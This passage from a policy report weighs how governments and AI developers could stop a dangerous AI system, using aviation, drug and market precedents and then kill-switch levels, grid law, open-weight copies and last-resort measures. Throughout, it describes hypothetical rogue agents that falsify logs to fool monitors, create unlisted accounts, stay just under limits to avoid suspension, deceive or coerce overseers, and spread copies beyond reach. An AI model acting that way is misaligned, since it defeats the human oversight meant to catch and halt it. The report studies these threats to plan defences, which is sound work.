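An official who trusted the forecast could therefore have put the chance of another crash before July at about 2%. The next crash came within three months. That could have been bad luck, but the forecast also assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly, which Boeing had reason to doubt. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, later told investigators that he had not known of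 that test and was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

An authority that relied on an AI developer's risk estimate could make the same mistake. For example, the estimate might assume that the developer's staff would notice a misbehaving agent within an hour, even though the developer's undisclosed test results showed that they often didn't.

By 12 March, two days after the second crash, authorities in at least ten countries, including China, Britain and France, had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said its review gave no basis for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed officials the flight paths from the two crashes laid over each other. It also told them that a part from the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up, which is when MCAS operates. Bahrami told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet, and the order came at 3 pm.

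A later government review found that the FAA had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overridden its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. Officials received preliminary flight data on 11 March but struggled to interpret it, and some early information suggested MCAS was not to blame (Airliner Watch, 2023). The other countries accepted the risk of grounding the aircraft for the wrong reason, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a shared cause before it would act.

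The deadly delay came before the second crash, when the FAA already had a forecast and no other government had yet put it under pressure. No one died because of the wait after that crash. The two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The American grounding, which the FAA had called temporary, lasted 20 months.

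### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. In March 2000 it received the results of a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but on the final count 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not yet order a company to change a drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck, which added a warning about the heart results in April 2002 and kept the drug on sale.

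The answer came from a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This trial did have a placebo group, and it showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after the trial's safety monitors recommended stopping. The FDA never ordered a withdrawal. It would normally have had to offer Merck a hearing first, and the government had hardly ever used its emergency power to suspend a drug immediately.

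David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed such estimates but later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

For more than four years, a warning sign had two plausible explanations, and nobody had to find out by a fixed date which was true. Disputes about AI models can stall in the same way. If attacks on hospitals rose after the release of a new model, its developer could reply that the attackers would have managed just as well with a rival's. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said other models could produce the same code as Fable 5. Officials could test such a claim in days by giving several models the same task. They would still need the power to demand the test and a rule about whether the model stays available during testing. Congress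 gave the FDA part of this in 2007 by letting it require new safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

### The five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). An investment firm had set a computer program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows a broad index of American shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Meanwhile, orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level.

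At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. It does this automatically when a falling price is about to trigger a chain of sell orders that would push the price much lower. Nobody at the exchange had to decide whether the fall was an error, an attack or a response to bad news. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised (Drum, 2010).

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one recovery is not enough to show that the pause caused it. But the selling firm's program kept running until 2:51, so prices did not rise simply because it had stopped.

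An automatic pause works only where someone has installed it, and this one covered only the futures contract. A second crisis began at about the same moment in individual shares, some of which traded for a penny, but the market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. After the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worked with the exchanges to extend automatic pauses to individual shares whose prices moved too far.

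### Knight Capital

Two years later Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no such stop on the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. An old program on that server could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order. After the market opened at 9:30 am, it sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 small ones.

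The firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but employees did not normally read such messages. Once the market opened, senior staff could see an enormous position building in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate these positions grew, an automatic stop at the limit would have been triggered after about one second.

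Knight's engineers could have disconnected the program at any time, but they had no instructions about when to do so. They searched for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

Outsiders limited some of the damage but did not stop its source. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that new circuit breakers had paused trading in some individual shares, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares and cancelled trades in six of them. Knight Capital Group (2012) needed $400 million from investors within days to keep operating, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million.

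The regulator already required brokers to have automatic limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, and five months before the failure its chief executive signed a certificate meant to confirm this. Nobody had asked what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data, but it fixed only the problem that had caused that loss.

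This is a discouraging precedent for any law that requires AI developers to have a kill switch. A company could have the switch and the paperwork and still hesitate to shut its system down, unless inspectors made it rehearse a shutdown and checked who had the authority to start one.

### What made action fast

The exchange stopped the futures market quickly because it had a clear trigger, the authority to act on it, and a default of halting trading before investigating. The FAA had the authority, but nothing grounded the aircraft automatically, and its default was to let them fly. Knight's engineers had the means to stop trading, but they had no trigger for doing so and no default to follow. All three features can carry over to AI, though some much better than others.

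A clear trigger is one a computer can check without understanding the situation. An AI developer could limit how many machines an agent may start, how much money it may spend or how many outside systems it may contact, and suspend the agent if it exceeded any of these limits. A rule that suspended any test agent reaching the open internet might have stopped the July break-in early. Broader triggers, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's reference to a model pursuing an unintended goal, require human judgement, so they cannot work as fast as software.

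Numerical limits also have a weakness in AI that they don't have in markets, where share prices don't adjust themselves to avoid a trading halt. An AI agent might deliberately stay just under a known limit to avoid suspension, for example by starting 99 machines an hour when the limit is 100. This is a good reason to keep circuit breakers mainly for accidents, as Gruetzemacher does, and to use deliberate steps of increasing severity against a system that is working against its operators.

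An exchange's practice of authorizing staff in advance to act would also work well within an AI company. A developer can tell the engineer on duty to suspend a model if it passes a set limit, without asking the chief executive first, and promise not to punish false alarms. Cloud companies could write similar powers into their contracts, much as traders accept an exchange's rules when they join. Governments would find this harder because most lack a clear power to stop a model, and regulators see almost none of what a model does, whereas an exchange sees every trade on its market. With open-weight models, no one can monitor and stop every copy.

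The default matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. An approved drug or aircraft stays in use until somebody makes the case against it, whereas the exchange's software was designed on the assumption that a pause would do less harm than a crash. Stopping first is easy to justify when the stop is short and narrow. Suppose pausing one customer's agents for a minute costs $1,000 in lost work and would prevent $10 million of damage if the danger were real. The pause is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. If the same alarm shut down a whole model at a cost of $50 million, the stop would cost more than the damage it prevented, even if every alarm were genuine.

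Stopping a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, so pausing by default suits individual accounts and agents best. Even there, a pause helps only if someone can use the time. Five seconds was enough for traders and their programs to reconsider their orders, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought this might be too short after a major news event. An engineer might need hours to read an agent's logs, so an automatic pause for AI would have to last until a person had looked at the evidence. It would not affect copies already running elsewhere.

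In three of the four cases, people also knew straight away which product or market was in trouble, and Knight's staff at least knew the trades were their own. Officials dealing with an AI system may not have this advantage. In the incidents of summer 2026, the developers themselves took days or months to notice and trace what their models had done.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might respond to a crisis without knowing who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had a different group of players, who took the parts of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50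 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

The scenario had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents under no one's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

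The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the spread | Essential partner |

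The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with a rogue AI. A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than a delay. If Washington began by threatening Beijing, the two governments might waste the days when they could still have contained the agents together.

Players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are useful because they let the government start part of its response during *t*(attribute), before investigators finish tracing the attack.

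All four groups doubted that the government could shut down the machines under attack on a wide scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which to unplug first or how to coordinate with the many companies, some foreign, that made and ran them. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

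Two groups also discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### What a role-play can and cannot show

Exercises like this are good at revealing what information people would want in a crisis but lack. All four groups asked who was responsible and whether a targeted shutdown was possible, so those gaps are probably not specific to one group. Such exercises can also expose conflicts between plans that each look sensible separately, such as deterring China and cooperating with it.

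The exercise cannot show how fast a real government would decide, because the organisers fixed the length of the meeting and wrote the week's delay into the story. They also wrote both turns in advance, so the agents spread no matter what the players recommended, and the exercise did not test whether isolating data centres on the first day would have contained the agents. A player who recommends cutting off a city's power does not have to deal with the effects on its hospitals, and so might be bolder than a real official.

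The players were also unrepresentative of government. In the third run, 11 of the 12 were analysts, 9 of them junior. The organisers chose the scenario to explore loss of control, so the players' concern about rogue AI is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. The organisers plan further runs in which some players may have better tools for tracing the attack. Comparing those groups with the earlier ones would provide stronger evidence, because it could show whether faster attribution changes what people decide.

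### Plans for an emergency

The players asked for a detailed response plan, and researchers had already proposed parts of one. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, name the events that would activate them and hold regular drills. They also proposed a dedicated emergency unit, government inspectors based inside AI companies, as at American nuclear plants, and a hotline answered by people who could recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, employees of an AI company are alarmed by a new system but do not know whom in government to call.

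RAND's July 2025 report on loss of control gives developers more of the work. Somani and colleagues want AI companies to write down when and how staff should escalate a problem, to practise doing it, and to prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. They think governments should agree on what counts as loss of control, consider making incident reports compulsory, and keep track of large amounts of computing power. The Knight Capital incident is a good argument for written escalation instructions, which cost little and do not require anyone to predict the exact failure.

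*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, calls the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation that leaves open who has the authority to do what. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks and preparing policies in advance for particular scenarios. Under its proposals, AI companies would help revise the government's playbooks for cyber incidents and take part in regular exercises, and officials would review each incident afterwards. It also suggests discussing incident response with adversaries, as the RAND players wanted to do when they asked for a private channel to China.

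All three proposals are mainly about preparing people to decide. Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework is about what a decision could still achieve. It separates emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only for the first kind. The second kind requires earlier work to make it less likely. For example, engineers could build robots that accept commands only with a cryptographic key held by humans, or fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

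For emergencies that people can still end, Gruetzemacher matches the response to the severity. The mildest cases need at most the shutdown of a single data centre. More serious ones justify closing groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most extreme response, cutting power and industrial production, could affect billions of people and would need the highest political approval. The circuit breakers should disconnect an AI system by default if it disables them.

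The distinction is useful for deciding where to spend money beforehand, but much less useful during an emergency, when officials may not know which kind they face. The framework also leaves detecting and confirming the danger largely to others, but its harshest measures require very high confidence that the emergency is real. Gruetzemacher admits officials may be unable to get that confidence quickly. The FAA waited three days for that sort of confidence about an aircraft, even though the manufacturer was helping to investigate.

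Governments have adopted some of these steps, mostly those that help them learn of an incident:

| Step | Recommended by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Somani and colleagues | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027; no general federal duty in the United States and none in Britain |
| Safe channels for employees to raise concerns | Somani and colleagues, CNAS | Legal protection in California and a confidential reporting tool in the EU |
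| A government centre of technical expertise | CNAS | Exists in the United States, but with only voluntary access to models; the EU's office is larger and can demand access |
| Exercises with AI companies | Wasil and colleagues, CNAS | The US cybersecurity agency held two in 2024, mainly about cyber incidents |
| Set triggers for an emergency response | Wasil and colleagues | In the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not passed |
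| Automatic circuit breakers | Gruetzemacher | Not in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require shutdown controls but not automatic ones |

China has gone further in written planning, with its emergency guide and national emergency plan of 2025. A written plan would have helped Knight's engineers, who had none, more than it would have helped the FAA. The FAA already had procedures, a forecast and full authority, but it still relied on pilots to cope until Boeing had repaired the software.

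## Would a shutdown order reach every running copy?

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX took effect within hours because every plane had a registration number and a known owner, and nobody could quickly copy one. An AI model is a set of files that people can copy freely. To stop a model completely, officials need to know how many copies are running, who controls the machines, and how to stop each copy without cutting off too many other people.

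### From a single account to the power grid

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the software that customers use down to the hardware and cables it depends on. Each level has its own owners, and at each level an action can be narrow or broad. For a hosted model, the main levels are:

| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow action | Broad action | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
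| User account | The model's provider | Block one customer | Block every customer in a country | Lawful users in the blocked group |
| Model service | The model's provider | Disable one capability | Withdraw the model | Everyone who relies on the model |
| Data centre | Its operator, or a cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Shut the building | The building's other customers |
| Network | Internet carriers and exchanges | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many networks | Anyone whose traffic uses the same links |
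| Electric power | The utility or grid operator | Cut off one building | Cut off a district | Homes and hospitals on the same lines |

A measure near the bottom of the table can be less drastic than one higher up. Disconnecting one chip may affect a single customer, whereas withdrawing a popular model affects millions of people. Officials therefore need to compare particular actions as well as levels.

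The right measure also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues say that if a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider could stop them by filtering internet addresses or restricting access to the service. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and those who control them would have to coordinate.

Most current planning concerns the top two rows. DW explains that the AI Kill Switch Act relies on the company's own controls over its model. OpenAI has overhauled its response system since the July break-in and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Its plan includes an AI monitor that watches for suspicious behaviour. Such a system could save hours when agents are running on OpenAI's own machines,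 but it could not switch off a copy running on someone else's machines.

### A licensed model on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University arrange the possible responses to a loss of control as a ladder with six rungs, and cutting the power comes last. They illustrate it with the mid-sized firm described earlier, whose hacking agent runs in a shared data centre. After several weeks of breaking into hospitals and other organisations, the agent starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. A different person or company has to act at each rung:

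1. **Detect the problem.** The firm and the developer must notice what the agent is doing. The agent sends the firm falsified logs, so its monitoring shows nothing wrong.
2. **Disconnect voluntarily.** The firm or a cloud provider must cancel the agent's passwords and other means of access. The agent has created extra ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list.
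3. **Shut down the model.** Only the developer could do this, and its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.
4. **Shut down the facility.** The data centre's operator must switch off the machines. It may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order it to act, but that takes time.
5. **Force a network disconnection.** Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator must block every route out of the building. If they miss one, the agent stays online. The legal powers to compel them are unsuitable, untested or both.
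6. **Cut the grid power.** The utility or grid operator must disconnect the building. Backup generators may keep it running, or the agent may be using machines outside the United States.

The failures on the ladder's first three rungs come from the story, while the other three rungs list general problems. Some evidence supports the failures on the first two rungs. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in tests can evade monitoring, and say that agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about.

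If each of the first five of the six rungs failed in one incident out of five, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 incidents (0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032). But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause the failures itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. In the example, the falsified logs defeat the first rung and delay all the others, because nobody orders a shutdown until someone knows there is a problem.

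The fourth rung is the most promising. The operator can turn off a known set of machines and leave its other customers connected, whereas a power cut would stop everyone in the building. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* warns that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. That is a fair worry about a request, but Anthropic's behaviour in June suggests that a binding order can overcome this reluctance, at least with a company that has a lot to lose.

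Colgan and colleagues similarly think that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak backstop. They also criticize current proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how anyone would do it. That criticism applies fairly well to the AI Kill Switch Act in this case. The Act would probably cover the developer, which has no control over the agent, but not the mid-sized firm, which would be covered only if its revenue from the model reached $500 million a year.

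### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power in the building where it runs, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They conclude that even if officials knew which building's power to cut, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

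In the United States, federal regulators mainly oversee the high-voltage network and wholesale electricity trade, while states regulate utilities' sales to their customers. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that neither set of rules provides for urgently disconnecting a customer whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere during the case.

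Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the government has generally used these orders to let power stations run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. The section is meant to maintain the electricity supply, so a lawyer would need a very strained reading of it to justify cutting off a customer's power.

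In 2026 the department began using the same power on data centres. In January it let grid operators in Texas, the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic tell data centres to stop taking power from the grid, according to Bisnow. Under the orders, the data centres would run entirely on their own generators instead, for as long as necessary and free of the usual limits on noise and emissions. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* describes a similar order in May for PJM, the largest US grid operator, to be used as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts. These orders take data centres off the grid but keep their computers running, so they are not a precedent for a shutdown.

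Section 215A of the Act comes closer. It lets the Energy Secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid once the president has declared that an electronic attack threatens it. This might cover an agent attacking power stations, but it would be a poor fit for one extorting money from hospitals.

Grid operators cannot cut power to data centres on their own authority. PJM said in August that it would need the cooperation of individual states to curtail their supply, Slashdot reports. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that federal regulators rejected a plan in October to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages. These disputes concern shortages, which are far more familiar to regulators than rogue software.

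#### What happens when the grid connection fails

Even a lawful power cut might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In Virginia, about 40 data centres switched abruptly to backup generators in February 2025 after a high-voltage line failed, according to Awesome Capital (2026). Another transmission fault there took roughly 70 facilities off the grid in July 2024.

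A protective relay between the data centre and the grid automatically disconnects the site when it senses a disturbance that could damage the equipment, according to Energy Central. The site then runs on its own power. A utility that cut the supply to stop a rogue agent would trigger the same response, because engineers built these systems to keep computers running through a loss of grid power.

If the utility cut the power to a site with enough diesel for 48 hours, the servers would run for those 48 hours, and longer if a fuel lorry arrived. Officials could block the lorry or send someone in to turn off the generators. But a person who can get into the generator room with the operator's help can probably get the servers turned off too, which is the fourth rung again.

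Some sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, whose plans include building their own power supplies. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of them. To cut power from outside to those that use gas turbines, officials would need the gas supplier to shut off the gas, which would require yet another legal power.

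Cutting off many sites at once would also endanger the power grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance. A sudden fall in demand can damage equipment or cause blackouts. The Virginia operators coped with the loss of less than 2 gigawatts in the 2024 and 2025 events. ZURB describes a line fault near Washington that removed 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand in about 30 seconds and made lights flicker as far away as Chicago. An order against a whole cluster of data centres would therefore have to be carried out in stages, which would give an agent more time.

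Grid operators also know little about these customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) finds that they lack assured ways to see, control and check how very large users behave, although single sites now draw more than a gigawatt. A working group of the reliability body NERC, quoted in E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, says some data centres do not share enough information about when they switch to backup power. New standards on this would help the grid even if a rogue AI never appears.

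Colgan and colleagues limit their conclusion to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines. They accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A president who believed that millions of lives were at stake would probably not wait for a court, but ignoring the law would not stop the generators from starting.

### Running a model takes far fewer machines than training it

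Governments can find the largest data centres easily, since they use as much electricity as a city. A dangerous copy could run in a much smaller place. Training a model requires a rough total of

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the job takes about 14,000 chips 100 days.

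To run the model, the owner mainly needs enough memory to hold it. At one byte for each of its trillion parameters, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. One server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which is enough. It draws roughly 14 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen average American homes and too little to prompt a utility to investigate. The chips that trained the model could run more than 1,700 copies of it.

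This is why, as Colgan and colleagues point out, more places can run a system than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot. Watching the biggest data centres is a good way to find out who is training the next frontier model, but it is much less useful for finding every copy of a model already deployed.

Closing the large sites would still slow the system down. One server can do only so much work, and an operation that needs a thousand agents at once needs a lot of hardware. If an order reduced 1,700 copies to 10, the remaining copies would take 170 times as long to do the same work. That could give defenders time to repair their systems, as long as the remaining copies did not obtain more machines.

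### Why nobody can recall open weights

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them, so it can't contact every user the way a carmaker contacts owners in a recall. It may know how many times people downloaded the files from one website, but not how many further copies they made. Users also adapt models and compress them to fit smaller machines. This changes the files, so an automatic search for exact copies would miss these versions.

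The chance of a complete recall falls quickly as copies multiply. If an order has a probability *r* of reaching each copy, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it reaches all *n* of them is

*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a shutdown order has a 99% chance of stopping each copy (*r* = 99%), independently of the others, which is far better than any government could expect. The chance of stopping every copy would then be 37% with 100 copies and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 copies.

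An order could still remove the files from download sites and stop cloud companies from offering the model as a service. Many people use large open-weight models through these companies because they don't own suitable machines, so the order could take away much of the computing power used to run the model, even if thousands of private copies remained. A government could also make it illegal to run the model, which would deter businesses more than criminals.

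Whether a partial shutdown is enough depends on the danger. Stopping nine-tenths of the activity would prevent most of the harm from mass-produced scams, but a single remaining copy could help someone make a biological weapon. If the copies can spread by themselves, the remaining ones may also replace those that officials removed, as happens with computer worms. When a few copies are enough to do great harm, the last chance for full control is before the weights are published.

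### When the machines are abroad

An American order binds people and companies under American authority. It can reach some machines abroad, because US cloud companies own data centres in many countries and the US government can order the parent company to shut them down. If a local company owns the machines, US officials need the host government's help. That government must be convinced that the danger is real, find a law that lets it act and identify the owner. Formal requests for legal assistance between countries often take months, although cyber agencies can pass on a warning the same day.

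The host may also refuse because it suspects Washington is inventing a danger to hold back a competitor, or because it wants to study the system before destroying it. The players in RAND's exercise regarded China as an essential partner against a rogue AI, but they would have needed to convince Beijing that the warning was sincere.

States could also use force instead of persuasion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from a reckless bid for dominance, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they propose clear escalation ladders and building AI facilities far from cities.

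Bombing a data centre could stop a rival's project during training, which needs a large and conspicuous site. It would work much less well against a finished model on scattered servers. A state could bomb the data centre where it first detected the system and learn a day later that another copy was running in a third country. The attack might also end any cooperation in finding the remaining copies.

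### RAND's last resorts

The most extreme case is a hostile system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that the danger to humanity is imminent and that officials would accept enormous damage to stop it.

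#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds it highly uncertain how well this would work against an AI, and nobody could learn the real effect without setting off a weapon. The pulse's electric field could peak at 50,000 volts per metre, but a windowless building with metal siding would reduce that about tenfold for the equipment inside, and many data centres have fairly solid walls.

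One explosion produces a strong pulse over only roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses would also cripple the power grids and telephones needed to fight back, and a system with shielded equipment or stored backups might recover sooner than people did. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launch for a first strike and retaliate.

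Vermeer concludes that if officials knew which places to target, they would do better to cut the power there than to use an electromagnetic pulse. If they did not know, the pulse would have to be almost global. It is hard to think of a situation in which a pulse would be the best choice.

#### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three approaches:

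- **Disrupt the routing system that directs traffic between networks.** The government would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **Disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, so this is more practicable. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, which might last about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
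- **Physically disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables.** There are more than 1,000 active exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links. Disabling the most important ones would slow traffic badly without stopping it.

The directory exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so its loss would probably hinder people more than software. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled with the same outage.

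#### Specialised AI

The last option is to fight the system with other software. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would need to break into computers as well as its target does.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because their operators could give them whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing resources it could find. But nobody has built them for this purpose. A tool that waits for human approval may be too slow to stop the rogue AI, and one that acts without it could become a second system that nobody controls. An off switch would reduce that risk, though the rogue AI might find the switch and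 use it.

Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the three, perhaps sending in hunter/killer AI first and then restricting the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading, but he doubts that even this would be enough. His preliminary assessment deliberately excludes local measures and any that require long negotiations with other countries, so it does not show that governments acting together would fail. He thinks they would have a better chance with coordinated local measures if they agreed on them before a crisis.

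### Controls on chips and cloud customers

Several proposals would make copies easier to find or harder to run. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location checks to the chips' built-in software.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, its distance is at most

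300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

That could show that a chip sold to a company in Texas has not moved to Asia, but not which model the chip was running or for whom. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the software update technically manageable and expect more trouble with enforcement, such as verifying that owners have scrapped their old chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues also support identity checks on customers, like those at banks. If cloud companies checked everyone who rented large amounts of computing power, investigators who had traced an attack to a particular machine could quickly learn who was paying for it. This would speed up attribution, but it would not alert anyone to an attack. The firm in the Brown example would pass every check because it is a real company with a verified account, and the agent acts in its name.

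More than two dozen researchers propose a more radical step, pausing the training of new frontier models for about ten years. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain that manufacturers would switch to chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Holliday adds that manufacturers could restrict these chips to approved models.

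The approved list matters more for containment than the pause does. If chips checked the list regularly, removing a model from it could stop every copy running on them, including copies of open weights, which would be the closest thing to a recall. But chips already in use would still run any model, and whoever controlled the list would hold a kill switch over much of the economy, with the same risks of error and capture that critics see in smaller kill switches.

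Jason Rebholz, who runs the security firm Evoke Security, calls a universal kill switch "near impossible to implement today" in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests making an inventory of agents and giving each its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. These steps would have strengthened the second rung of the Brown ladder, though an agent able to create new accounts might still evade it.

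In a case like Brown's, the kind of advance authority suggested earlier for cloud contracts might help more than any new chip, if the data centre's leases included it and it also covered backup power. This would need no change to electricity law, but it would bind only the operators who agreed to it, and another copy of the agent might be running in a building whose owner had not signed.

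## Past efforts to stop software that had already spread

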